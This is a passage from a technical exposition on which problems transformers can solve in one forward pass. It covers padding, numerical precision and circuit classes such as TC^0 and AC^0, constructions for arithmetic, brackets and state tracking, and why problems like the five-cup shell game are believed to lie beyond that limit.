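Padding adds width but not depth. The padding tokens are all present before the pass begins, so a chain of dependent steps still cannot be longer than the number of layers. A generated token, by contrast, carries a result from the last layer back to the first. The circuit simulation still applies because $n + n^k$ is a polynomial number of tokens. *Looped Transformers* restates that, at fixed depth, polynomial padding cannot take a transformer beyond TC^0.

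London and Kanade reached the same class by simulating circuits directly. In their construction, each pause token represents a gate or a wire, and the position vectors describe how the circuit connects them. The transformer uses two layers for each level of gates, much as in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, where the prompt itself describes the circuit. This gives exactly TC^0 with log precision but exactly AC^0 with constant precision, where a clamped total can show whether any input is 1 but not how many are.

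At constant precision, padding cannot fully replace added layers. For any number of layers, transformers with some larger number can solve more problems, even when both the shallower and deeper transformers may use polynomially many pause tokens. The proof uses a theorem about AC^0 circuits and does not depend on a conjecture.

### Whether padding is necessary

A circuit whose size is some fixed power of n can simulate a transformer that has no pause tokens. Some problems in AC^0 need larger circuits, so London and Kanade conclude that pause tokens strictly increase the power of constant-precision transformers. Their proof allows unrelated weights for each prompt length. Their result for uniform families is weaker, since it fixes the number of layers and uses more than polynomially many pause tokens.

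They could not prove a gap at log precision, which they attribute to weak lower bounds for threshold circuits. The best lower bounds on the number of wires are only slightly above n, while attention between all pairs of positions already takes n² wires. However, Li and colleagues proved a gap for transformers that may use different weights for each input length. In that setting, transformers whose width is proportional to log n are strictly weaker than those of polynomial width, which match TC^0 without any padding.

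A counting argument explains the gap. Describing the narrower transformer's weights and position vectors takes $n(\log n)^2$ bits, up to a constant factor, so there are roughly $2^{n(\log n)^2}$ such transformers for each input length $n$. But there are $2^{n^2}$ yes-or-no functions of the first $2 \log n$ input bits, and a polynomial-size lookup table can compute any of them. The narrower transformers therefore cannot compute most of these functions once $n$ is large. The argument doesn't apply to uniform families.

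In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) conjecture that padding is necessary in the uniform case too. They expect that unpadded transformers with about log n bits at each position cannot cover all of AC^0 at constant precision or all of TC^0 at log precision, unless circuit classes of different sizes unexpectedly collapse.

The same paper finds that the results for padded transformers depend on precision and depth, but almost not at all on attention type or width. The main condition is that each position has at least about log n bits in total, enough to distinguish the n positions. A transformer can meet this condition with about log n numbers of constant size or with a few numbers of about log n bits each. Constant-size numbers give AC^0, even with polynomial width, because a single number cannot store a count. Numbers of about log n bits can,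 so they give TC^0.

Uniformity makes only a technical difference. Using a single set of weights for all lengths corresponds to the stricter version of uniform TC^0, while the looser version corresponds to a family of transformers that a log-memory program can build. To imitate averaging hard attention, softmax has to become sharper as prompts get longer, and Svete and colleagues leave open whether one fixed set of weights can do this. They also use fixed-point rounding in their constructions to turn small differences into exact decisions, and warn that their upper bounds may not hold for floating-point arithmetic.

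### Counting without padding

For unpadded transformers, the programming language C-RASP gives a more exact description than circuits do. *Counting Like Transformers* defines it as a language whose programs can test which token is at a position, count the positions so far that meet a condition, and add or compare counts. To check brackets, a program marks every position at which it has counted more closing brackets than opening ones. The brackets match if the final counts are equal and there are no marks. In `())(`, both counts are 2, but the third position is marked, so the brackets don't match.

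*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that C-RASP is equivalent to softmax transformers that round to constant precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention. These transformers mask later positions and have no position vectors. A program that nests counts k deep corresponds to a transformer with k layers. The bracket program counts marks that themselves depend on counts, so it needs two layers.

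They also proved that every added layer increases what these transformers can do. Consider the language of strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's (aabba has three blocks). A transformer with k layers can recognize this language for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3. The proof turns each string into a path by plotting the number of a's read so far against the number of b's. A comparison such as "twice the a's is at most three times the b's" becomes a straight line on this plot. With a fixed set of lines, there is always some large rectangle that no line crosses. The innermost comparisons never change inside that rectangle, so constants can replace them, which removes one level of nesting. After enough repetitions, only one level of counting remains, and it cannot detect the order of the letters, which the language still depends on.

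Trained models came close to this prediction. On five blocks, accuracy rose from 51% with two layers to 100% with three, the predicted minimum. On ten blocks, it rose from 77% with seven layers to 96% with eight, again the predicted minimum. On twelve blocks, however, accuracy was only 62% with ten layers, which should have been enough.

If attention also rounds its sums, transformers can express much less of C-RASP. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reports that the fragment with only positive coefficients has the same power as fully constant-precision transformers, and therefore the same power as the logic of "at some earlier position". However, the fragment can be far more compact than the logic. To describe a string of exactly 1,000 a's, the logic needs a formula of depth 1,000, which would translate into a transformer with 1,000 layers.

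C-RASP lies strictly inside TC^0, but neither C-RASP nor AC^0 contains the other. C-RASP can compute majority, which AC^0 cannot, but it cannot look up the token at a position given in the prompt, which AC^0 can. Its counting operation corresponds to a head that gives every position the same weight, so it has no direct way to select a position by its content. Altabaa and colleagues quantified this limitation on a retrieval task with m-bit keys. One softmax head can solve the task with width proportional to m, whereas a C-RASP program needs size at least about $2^m/m$.

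### Which setting fits deployed models

Deployed models use 8- or 16-bit numbers for prompts of every length. Strictly speaking, this is constant precision, which limits them to AC^0 once prompts are long enough. But the base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is about 17, so at current prompt lengths 16-bit numbers are close to log precision. Hardware that multiplies 16-bit numbers also often keeps running totals in 32-bit floating point. A running count that adds 1 at a time then stops increasing at 16,777,216 instead of 256, well above the length of most prompts.

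The bound also depends on which numbers have low precision. Developers often store a model's weights at low precision but keep the activations, the values the model computes during the pass, at higher precision. London and Kanade found that padded transformers with constant-precision weights can still reach TC^0 if their activations have log precision and their feed-forward blocks can apply exact thresholds. If the activations also have constant precision, the transformers are limited to AC^0.

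Experiments suggest that AC^0 is too strict a bound for counting at moderate lengths. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 32 bits, and the models computed majority correctly on strings of up to 256 bits. They did not learn parity, although TC^0 allows it. Across 16 tasks that tested longer inputs, C-RASP predicted 13 outcomes correctly, while AC^0 and TC^0 each predicted 8. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TC^0, because an upper bound can only rule tasks out, not guarantee that training will solve the rest. C-RASP was also wrong on some tasks. For example, the models learned to find an earlier occurrence of a token and output the one that followed it, which no C-RASP program can do for all lengths.

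TC^0 is the safer bound for showing that a model cannot do something, because the model cannot solve a problem outside TC^0 at either precision. Showing that a model can do something requires an explicit construction, and many constructions assume padding or log precision. The table lists the classes for a fixed number of layers.

| Precision | Attention | Padding tokens | Languages recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
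| Constant, no position vectors | Softmax, strictly earlier positions | None | Exactly those definable with "at some earlier position" |
| Constant | Softmax or averaging over ties | None | Within AC^0 |
| Constant, width at least about log n | Softmax or averaging over ties | Polynomially many | Exactly AC^0 |
| Constant, no position vectors | One earlier position | None | Exactly the star-free languages, strictly inside AC^0 |
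| Logarithmic | One position, either direction | None | Within AC^0 |
| Constant except inside attention, no position vectors | Softmax, no later positions | None | Exactly C-RASP, strictly inside TC^0 |
| Logarithmic or polynomial | Softmax or averaging over ties | None | Within TC^0 |
| Logarithmic or polynomial | Softmax or averaging over ties | Polynomially many | Exactly TC^0 |

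## Problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve

TC^0 contains most school arithmetic, including procedures that people carry out one digit at a time. According to Chiang, uniform threshold circuits of constant depth can add or compare two whole numbers with polynomially many bits, find the largest of n such numbers, add or multiply n of them together, and divide one by another, dropping the remainder. Of these operations, only adding n numbers, multiplying n numbers and dividing need threshold gates, because they involve counting.

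### Sorting and arithmetic

To sort a list, a circuit compares all pairs of items at once and counts, for each item, how many others belong before it. For the list 30, 10, 20, 10, the counts are 3, 0, 2 and 1, with the first 10 placed before the second. The circuit then puts each item in the position given by its count, starting from 0. Sorting n items this way takes about n² comparisons, more than a good serial program needs, but the depth stays constant. A transformer could make the comparisons in n² padding tokens, one for each pair.

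The circuit for a forward pass already contains an adder for n numbers, and a transformer can carry out the same method itself. Decimal digits show the steps for up to ten numbers:

1. Add up each column separately.
2. Split each column's total into its last digit, which stays, and its leading digit, which moves one column to the left.
3. Add the two digits that are now in each column.
4. Work out all the carries at once, as in the binary adder. A column with a sum of exactly 9 only passes on a carry, so a column receives one exactly when the nearest column to its right with a sum other than 9 has a sum of 10 or more.

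For 259 + 598 + 137 + 348 + 666, the steps give:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column total | 0 | 17 | 27 | 38 |
| Digit that stays | 0 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Digit that arrives from the right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Carry received | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit of the answer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the prompt ends with one extra token for each column, starting with the ones, and every digit's vector records its column. In the first layer, each extra token attends equally to all the digits in its column. The feed-forward block multiplies the average by the number of terms, which another head can supply, and splits the total into its leading digit and its last digit. In the second layer, each token reads the leading digit from the token before it and adds it to its own last digit. In the third, each token attends to the most recent earlier token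 whose sum isn't 9 and adds the carry from that sum. Three layers are enough for any number of columns. With more than ten numbers, each column has to cover several digits so that its total carries into only the next column.

Long multiplication adds shifted copies of one number, so it needs little beyond this adder. A circuit that multiplies can also count the 1s in a string. For example, 1011 × 1111 = 1,123,221, and the middle digit, 3, is the number of 1s in 1011. This works for longer strings if enough zeros separate the bits to leave room for the count. The count gives the parity, which AC^0 circuits cannot compute, so they cannot multiply either.

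Constant-depth threshold circuits can also multiply n numbers, even though this looks more serial. They use remainders to turn the product into a sum. For example, the powers of 3, starting from $3^1$, leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7, and this pattern repeats every six powers. To multiply 2, 4 and 5, a circuit looks up their exponents, which are also 2, 4 and 5, and adds them to get 11. $3^{11}$ leaves the same remainder as $3^5$, which is 5, and so does the true product, 40. The circuit does this for many small primes at once, which gives it enough remainders to determine the product. Converting the remainders back to binary also takes only constant depth.

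Division reduces to products of this kind through a power series for 1/b. Uniform circuits can do all this, by the 2002 theorem on which Chiang's bound for exact fractions depends. Hesse, Allender and Barrington (2014) retracted part of a corollary in *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”*, but the theorem on division still holds.

### Matching brackets

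Counting is enough to check whether brackets of one type are balanced, as in the C-RASP program for brackets. Hao and colleagues showed that even this problem is outside AC^0 when the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. With several types, each closing bracket must also match the type of its partner. A program would normally check this with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing the latest one at each closing bracket.

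A parallel algorithm can instead find the partners from nesting levels. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) points out that the height of the stack is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. An opening bracket's level is the height just after it, and a closing bracket's level is the height just before it. A closing bracket's partner is the most recent opening bracket at the same level, because everything between the two is nested more deeply.

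| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `[` | `]` | `)` | `[` | `(` | `]` | `)` |
| Level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Partner's position | | | 2 | 1 | | | 6 | 5 |
| Do the types match? | | | yes | yes | | | no | no |

The second half of this string would pass a test that only counts brackets.

A transformer can run the algorithm in three layers. In the first, a head attends equally to all positions so far, with a value of +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Multiplying the average by the number of positions gives the height and therefore the level. In the second layer, a closing bracket at position i with level $\ell_i$ finds its partner by giving each earlier opening bracket j the score

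$$2\ell_i\ell_j - \ell_j^2 + \frac{j}{n+1}$$

The first two terms sum to $-(\ell_i - \ell_j)^2$ plus a number that is the same for every j, so their sum is largest when the levels are equal. The last term is always below 1, so it only breaks ties, in favor of the most recent bracket. The feed-forward block then compares the types. In the third layer, a head checks whether any position has a mismatch or a negative height, and the last position checks that the final height is 0.

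Constant-depth threshold circuits can check whether a formula such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) is well formed, but they presumably cannot work out whether it is true. Here ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR and ¬ means NOT. Chiang notes that the first task is a bracket-matching problem, while the second is complete for NC^1.

### Shortcuts for step-by-step processes

The three-cup shell game also has a constant-depth solution, although the order of the swaps now matters. Number the cups 0, 1 and 2. For each swap, let c be the sum of the two cups' numbers modulo 3. The swap moves a ball from position x to c − x modulo 3. For example, swapping cups 1 and 2 gives c = 0, so a ball at 1 moves to −1, which is 2 modulo 3, and a ball at 0 stays there.

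Each swap reverses the sign of everything before it, so the ball's position is a sum with alternating signs. Let $s_t$ be +1 if the number of swaps up to move t is even and −1 if it is odd. If the ball starts at $x_0$, its position after move t is

$$x_t = s_t\Big(x_0 + \sum_{u \le t} s_u c_u\Big) \bmod 3$$

where $c_u$ is 0 for a move that leaves the cups alone. Here is an example that starts with the ball at 0:

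| Move | $c_t$ | $s_t$ | Running sum of $s_u c_u$ | Ball's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 0 and 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Leave alone | 0 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Swap 0 and 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Swap 0 and 1 | 1 | +1 | −2 | 1 |

Two layers can track the order of three cups as they are swapped. The first layer counts the swaps and computes the signs, and the second adds up the signed values. The sign has two possible values and the running sum modulo 3 has three, which gives six combinations, one for each order of the cups. *Symmetry in Time* (2026) uses the same two stages in a recurrent network that tracks the six symmetries of a triangle.

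In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues generalized this idea using a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965. The theorem shows that any finite automaton can be broken into a cascade of simpler ones, each of which receives the original input and the states of those before it. Some are memory units, which hold the last value written to them. The others are groups, sets of reversible moves such as rearrangements. An automaton is solvable if all its groups break down further into counters that wrap around at a prime number. The rearrangements of three cups, for example, break down into one counter that wraps around at 2 and another at 3.

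Liu and colleagues built a one-layer transformer for each of these parts. In the counter, a head attends equally to all earlier positions to get their sum, and the feed-forward block looks up the remainder. In the memory unit, a head attends to the position of the most recent write. The carries in the addition example work like a memory unit. "Carry" is written when the sum is 10 or more, "no carry" when it is 8 or less, and nothing when it is 9. Stacking the parts gives a transformer for any solvable automaton, with a depth that depends on the number of states but not on the number of moves.

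The group of rearrangements of four objects is also solvable, but the group for five is not. Liu and colleagues proved that log-precision transformers of constant depth and polynomial width cannot simulate any non-solvable automaton unless TC^0 = NC^1. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a shallow circuit can still compute whether a sequence of rearrangements of five objects amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Knowing this narrows the 120 possible results to 60, so a random guess among them is right one time in 60.

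*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to computer programs. Tracking a variable is solvable if the program only sets it to new values or adds to it, as in x = x + 5, with results that wrap around at some maximum. Tracking five or more variables is not solvable if the program can freely swap their values. The paper proves that log-precision transformers with averaging hard attention can handle every solvable case, and that they can handle no others unless TC^0 = NC^1.

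### Functions that look random

Some functions in TC^0 have no pattern that an efficient observer could detect, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. A pseudorandom function depends on a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key, no polynomial-time observer can tell its outputs from random ones, even by choosing the inputs. Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, constructed such functions in TC^0. For an input of n bits $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, one of them has the form

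$$f(x) = g^{\,a_0 \prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} a_i} \bmod p$$

where p is a large prime, g is a fixed number and $a_0, \ldots, a_n$ are the key. For the input 101, the exponent is $a_0 a_1 a_3$. Computing the exponent means multiplying many numbers together, which TC^0 allows. Raising g to that power is another such product if the circuit has the values $g, g^2, g^4, g^8, \ldots$ in advance and multiplies those that the exponent's binary digits select.

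This function is secure under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which says that nobody who sees only $g^a$ and $g^b$ can efficiently distinguish $g^{ab}$ from a random power of $g$. Naor and Reingold based a second construction on the difficulty of factoring. No polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary computers is publicly known for either problem in the settings that cryptographers use. However, Shor's 1994 quantum algorithms solve both, so a sufficiently large quantum computer could break these functions.

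Cryptographers have since turned to problems with no known efficient quantum algorithm that involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One approach multiplies a public random vector by a secret one, takes the remainder modulo q, and rounds away the low-order part. Threshold circuits can do all of this in constant depth. Earlier security proofs with polynomial q held only if the number of outputs the observer could see was fixed in advance. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) removed this restriction by rounding a block of such products and adding the results modulo q. Qian proved that the function is secure against quantum computers if certain lattice problems are hard for them, and verified the main theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it applies only when the inputs are random and the observer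 can't choose them.

Transformers with enough padding can compute every function in TC^0, so one of them could compute such a pseudorandom function in a single pass from a prompt that contains the key. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports that majority circuits of depth 5 are enough for Naor and Reingold's functions based on factoring. Merrill and Sabharwal's method uses two layers per level of gates, so a 10-layer transformer could evaluate such a circuit from a description in its prompt, although the description would be enormous.

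### Whether a given model has enough layers

A problem can lie in TC^0 and still need more layers than a particular model has. Strobl and colleagues place the matching of two types of brackets, nested at most two deep, in AC^0, a subclass of TC^0. But *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do this only if its width grows in proportion to the input length.

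The number of layers also depends on the algorithm. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a different method for brackets with two levels of nesting, which marks all adjacent matching pairs, then ignores them and marks the pairs that have become adjacent. This method needs more layers for each additional level, whereas the method that computes levels directly always takes three.

Wraparound counters involve a trade-off between depth and width. The one-layer counter of Liu and colleagues needs a feed-forward block that grows with the number of moves, because it stores a remainder for every possible sum. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an eight-layer counter that works at every length with the same weights. A cascade of ten such counters would fill an 80-layer model, although shallower constructions may exist.

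### Whether training finds the solution

Liu and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to simulate 19 automata. Each model received 100 random moves and had to output in a single pass the state after every move. They trained 20 models for each combination of automaton and number of layers. The percentages below are the share of states the models got right.

| Process | Solvable? | Layers | Best model | Median model |
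|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Yes | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Rearrangements of three objects | Yes | 5 | 100% | 81.3% |
| Rearrangements of four objects | Yes | 13 | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Even rearrangements of five objects | No | 7 | 100% | 77.2% |
| All rearrangements of five objects | No | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

With enough layers, the best models exceeded 99% on all 19 automata. The results for five objects do not contradict the theory, because a method whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length needs only seven layers for 100 moves. Solvability did not predict how many layers the models needed at this length.

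High accuracy doesn't reveal which algorithm a model has learned. Liu and colleagues found the clearest evidence about the algorithm in a task where a walker moves along a line with a wall at each end. In the first layer, heads spread their attention evenly, as they would to count moves. In a later layer, some heads attended to the last time the walker had reached a wall, since moves before that no longer affect its position. Both patterns match the construction in their proof. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is an open question when training favors algebraic shortcuts over methods that combine the moves in order or in a tree.

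The shortcuts failed on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues trained parity models on strings of 40 bits in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Accuracy fell sharply when they changed the proportion of 1s, and the errors were concentrated on counts that had been rare in training. A model that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is even would be expected to make these errors, since training gives it little reason to get the entries for rare counts right. Accuracy also dropped on strings longer than 40 bits. Varying the position numbers during training helped but did not solve the problem. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state one token at a time, made no errors in either test. Transformers also became reliable when they wrote down each state and were biased toward attending to recent tokens.

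*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found similar failures in models with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments. The transformers learned to track variables that never change and variables that the program overwrites, but lost accuracy on longer sequences. Models without position vectors failed as soon as sequences exceeded the training lengths, while those with rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode positions, stayed accurate up to about ten times those lengths. Constant-depth solutions exist for both tasks, so the TC^0 limit cannot explain these failures.

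For some functions in TC^0, no efficient training method can succeed from examples alone. Such a method could distinguish a pseudorandom function's outputs from random ones if it learned to predict them, which the security proof rules out. Qian shows that a feed-forward network with only two hidden layers can compute the lattice-based function. Under the same assumption about lattices, no polynomial-time learner, even on a quantum computer, can learn such networks from random examples. An exhaustive search could identify the key from a number of examples proportional to the key's length, but it would take exponential time.

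## Problems believed to be out of reach, and how firmly that is known

Nobody has found a constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuit that tracks five cups through arbitrary swaps. Most complexity theorists expect that none exists, but they have not proved it. Nearly every claim that a problem is too hard for one forward pass likewise depends on the unproven assumption that TC^0 differs from some larger class.

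### The S5 word problem and Barrington's theorem

The S5 word problem asks for the result of applying a sequence of rearrangements to five objects. It is in NC^1 because two-input gates can combine the rearrangements in a tree, as they do for parity.

Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is also as hard as anything in NC^1. His proof turns a circuit of logarithmic depth into a list of moves, each depending on a single input bit. It relies on commutators. The commutator of two moves a and b is the sequence "do a, do b, undo a, undo b", which has no overall effect if the order of a and b doesn't matter.

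Let a send whatever is under cup 1 to cup 2, and so on around the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1. Let b follow the cycle 1→3→5→4→2→1. To compute x AND y, make four conditional moves:

1. If x = 1, do a.
2. If y = 1, do b.
3. If x = 1, undo a.
4. If y = 1, undo b.

A ball that starts under cup 1 then moves as follows:

| x | y | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
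| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The ball ends under cup 3 if both bits are 1 and returns to cup 1 otherwise. When both bits are 1, the four steps move the contents of the five cups around the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is another five-cup cycle, like a and b, so renumbering the cups turns the list into one that performs a exactly when x AND y is true. That list can replace a single step in a longer list. For (x AND y) AND z, the renumbered list replaces step 1, its reverse replaces step 3, and z controls steps 2 and 4, for ten steps in total.

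NOT needs no extra moves. Undoing the final cycle unconditionally leaves the cups in place when the formula is true and moves them when it is false, and this correction can be merged into the last move. OR follows from AND and NOT. Each level of gates therefore multiplies the length of the list by at most 4. A circuit of depth $k \log_2 n$ needs at most

$$4^{k \log_2 n} = n^{2k}$$

moves, which is polynomial. An AC^0 circuit can write out the list, so a TC^0 circuit for the S5 word problem would give TC^0 circuits for everything in NC^1.

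With fewer than five cups, nested commutators soon stop having any effect. With two cups, every commutator leaves everything in place. With three, every commutator is a rotation, and rotations commute, so a commutator of commutators does nothing. Four cups allow one more level of nesting. With five, commutators of the 60 even rearrangements produce all 60 again, so the nesting can go as deep as the circuit requires. The same distinction between solvable and non-solvable groups determined which automata have known shortcuts.

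### Cups, code and chess

The shell game expresses the S5 word problem as ordinary text in which the correct next token depends on the whole list of swaps. Allowing only swaps does not make the problem easier, because any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps. Asking about only one ball does not make it easier either, because in Barrington's construction that ball's final position is enough to determine whether the formula is true.

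A short program can pose the same problem:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
b, e = e, b
a, b = b, a
c, a = a, c
print(a)
```

This program prints 3. If it had more lines of the same kind, a model that predicts the output directly after the code would have to track the five variables through every swap.

Predicting legal chess moves from a game record can require solving the S5 word problem, if we ignore the rules that end very long games as draws. Suppose White has a queen and four rooks on a1 to e1, in an order given only at the start of the text, and the second rank is empty. Black's king shuffles between g8 and h8 behind its pawns. The white moves a1a2, b1a1, a2b2 and b2b1 swap the pieces on a1 and b1. A rook or a queen could make any of these moves, so the notation doesn't show where the queen went. Swaps of neighboring pieces can produce any order of the five. Afterwards, the diagonal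 move b1c2 is legal only if the queen is on b1, so predicting whether it is legal requires working out the combined effect of the swaps.

### Why typical sequences are as hard as the worst

A problem can be hard in the worst case because of a few contrived instances. The S5 word problem is different because it is randomly self-reducible, meaning that a method for random instances can solve every instance. Take three moves $g_1, g_2, g_3$, to be done in that order, and choose three random rearrangements $h_1, h_2, h_3$. The disguised sequence is

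$$g_1h_1, \quad h_1^{-1}g_2h_2, \quad h_2^{-1}g_3h_3$$

where $h^{-1}$ undoes h. Each of the three new moves is equally likely to be any of the 120 rearrangements, independently of the others and of the original sequence. But $h_1$ and $h_2$ cancel, so the result is $g_1g_2g_3h_3$, and undoing $h_3$ gives the answer to the original problem.

Suppose a circuit gets two thirds of random sequences of length n right. A larger circuit can then solve any particular sequence of that length by making about 90n randomly disguised copies, solving them in parallel and taking the most common answer. The chance of error is so small that some fixed set of random choices works for all $120^n$ sequences, and these choices can be built into the circuit. The depth remains constant. So if non-uniform TC^0 and NC^1 differ, no TC^0 circuit family can get even two thirds of random sequences right at every length.

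### What each exclusion assumes

The other standard problem for NC^1 is Boolean formula evaluation, which means working out whether a Boolean formula is true. Buss proved in 1987 that it is in NC^1. Harder problems lie further along the chain of classes, and they can be excluded from TC^0 under a weaker assumption. In the table, TC^0 means the uniform class. NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, #P contains the problems of counting such solutions, and PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

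| Problem | Complete for | Outside TC^0 if |
|---|---|---|
| S5 word problem | NC^1 | TC^0 ≠ NC^1 |
| Boolean formula evaluation | NC^1 | TC^0 ≠ NC^1 |
| Path between two points of an undirected graph | L | TC^0 ≠ L |
| Path along one-way links | NL | TC^0 ≠ NL |
| Evaluating a given Boolean circuit | P | TC^0 ≠ P |
| Horn satisfiability | P | TC^0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string | P | TC^0 ≠ P |
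| Satisfiability of a Boolean formula | NP | TC^0 ≠ NP |
| Permanent of a matrix | #P | No assumption, for the stricter kind of uniformity |
| Planning | PSPACE | No assumption |

If TC^0 ≠ NC^1, the conditions in the rows below it also hold, but the reverse does not follow. If someone found a constant-depth method for five cups, TC^0 would equal NC^1, but circuit evaluation could still be out of reach. The five-cup problem, the most familiar example of a problem beyond one forward pass, therefore needs the strongest assumption.

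The classes also differ in how much depth their problems seem to need. A circuit can find paths in a graph by repeated doubling. It starts with pairs of points joined by one link, then finds pairs joined by paths of at most two links, then four, then eight, and so on, which takes about log n rounds. No comparable method is known for circuit evaluation, where a gate may depend on a chain of gates as long as the whole circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for evaluating a circuit described in the prompt therefore works only when that circuit has at most half as many levels as the model has layers.

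Horn satisfiability has the same kind of dependence. Its formulas consist of known facts, rules such as "if A and B, then C", and combinations of statements that must not all be true. A program can start from the facts, apply rules until nothing new follows, and then check whether the results include a forbidden combination. Each rule may depend on the previous conclusion, so the chain can be as long as the list of rules.

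Merrill and Sabharwal also list solving linear equations, $Ax = b$, as complete for P. This is true if the unknowns must be nonnegative, which makes the problem equivalent to linear programming. Without that condition, circuits of depth about $(\log n)^2$ can decide whether a solution exists. The unrestricted problem is still outside TC^0 if TC^0 ≠ NL.

Satisfiability is outside TC^0 if TC^0 ≠ NP, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. Even a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would not necessarily place it in TC^0.

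### Exclusions that need no assumption

Planning is the problem of deciding whether some sequence of actions leads from a starting situation to a goal, when each action has conditions and effects. Bylander showed in 1991 that a standard version is PSPACE-complete. Without relying on any conjecture, Merrill and Sabharwal rule out solving it in one forward pass, because uniform TC^0 lies in L, which is strictly smaller than PSPACE.

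The proof that more memory solves more problems uses diagonalization. It constructs a program that takes another program's text as input, runs that program on that text within some memory limit, and gives the opposite answer. No program within the limit can solve the same problem, because on its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. The simulation needs somewhat more memory than the limit, and polynomial memory is far more than enough when the limit is logarithmic. A TC^0 solution to a PSPACE-complete problem would put all of PSPACE in L, which this proof rules out.

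The permanent of a matrix is like the determinant, except that it adds every term instead of subtracting some. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. If each row is a worker, each column is a job, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do. Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is outside TC^0 under the stricter convention for uniformity.

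*The Parallelism Tradeoff* could not use Allender's theorem directly, because its circuits meet only the looser convention, so it assumes that TC^0 ≠ #P to rule out the permanent. Merrill and Sabharwal's later work on logic and Chiang's proof both give circuits that meet the stricter convention. Combining either result with Allender's theorem shows, without that assumption, that no log-precision transformer with fixed weights can compute the permanent in one pass for matrices of every size.

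These unconditional results have little bearing on tasks that an ordinary computer performs quickly. No one has proved that TC^0 differs from P, so no problem in P is known to be outside TC^0. Unconditional limits for such tasks exist only for weaker models, such as constant-precision transformers, which cannot compute parity, and transformers whose width is small compared with the prompt's length.

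### How weak the known lower bounds are

A counting argument shows that most functions need enormous circuits. Proving this for a particular, explicitly described function is hard, and the best lower bounds for threshold circuits are barely above the trivial one.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a depth-d threshold circuit for parity needs about

$$n^{1 + c^{-d}}$$

wires, with c ≈ 2.41. For a million bits, ignoring constant factors, the formula gives 11 million wires at depth 2, 1.2 million at depth 5 and 1.002 million at depth 10. A circuit needs a million wires merely to read the input. According to *TC0 wires*, nobody had published an improvement in the constant c by August 2026, whether for parity or for any problem complete for NC^1.

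Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022) proved lower bounds that match the best known ones for threshold circuits of depth above 2, for functions that AC^0 circuits can compute with a number of wires proportional to n. Those AC^0 circuits need only one more level than the threshold circuits in the lower bound. Bounds of this strength therefore don't distinguish problems that are hard at every constant depth from problems that become easy with one more level.

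Even depth 2 is poorly understood if each gate may give its inputs different weights. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) found a function that needs about $n^{2.5}$ gates, the first progress on the question in almost ten years. However, their function may take exponential time to compute, even with a solver for NP problems. For a function in P, they cite an earlier bound of only about $n^{1.5}$.

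Their method turns algorithms that analyze circuits into lower bounds. According to *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, reaching all of TC^0 would take an algorithm that decides whether any input makes a polynomial-size, depth-3 threshold circuit output 1, slightly faster than trying all $2^n$ inputs. The existence of such an algorithm would prove that some problem solvable by a nondeterministic machine in slightly more than polynomial time is outside TC^0. No such algorithm is known for unrestricted circuits of this kind.

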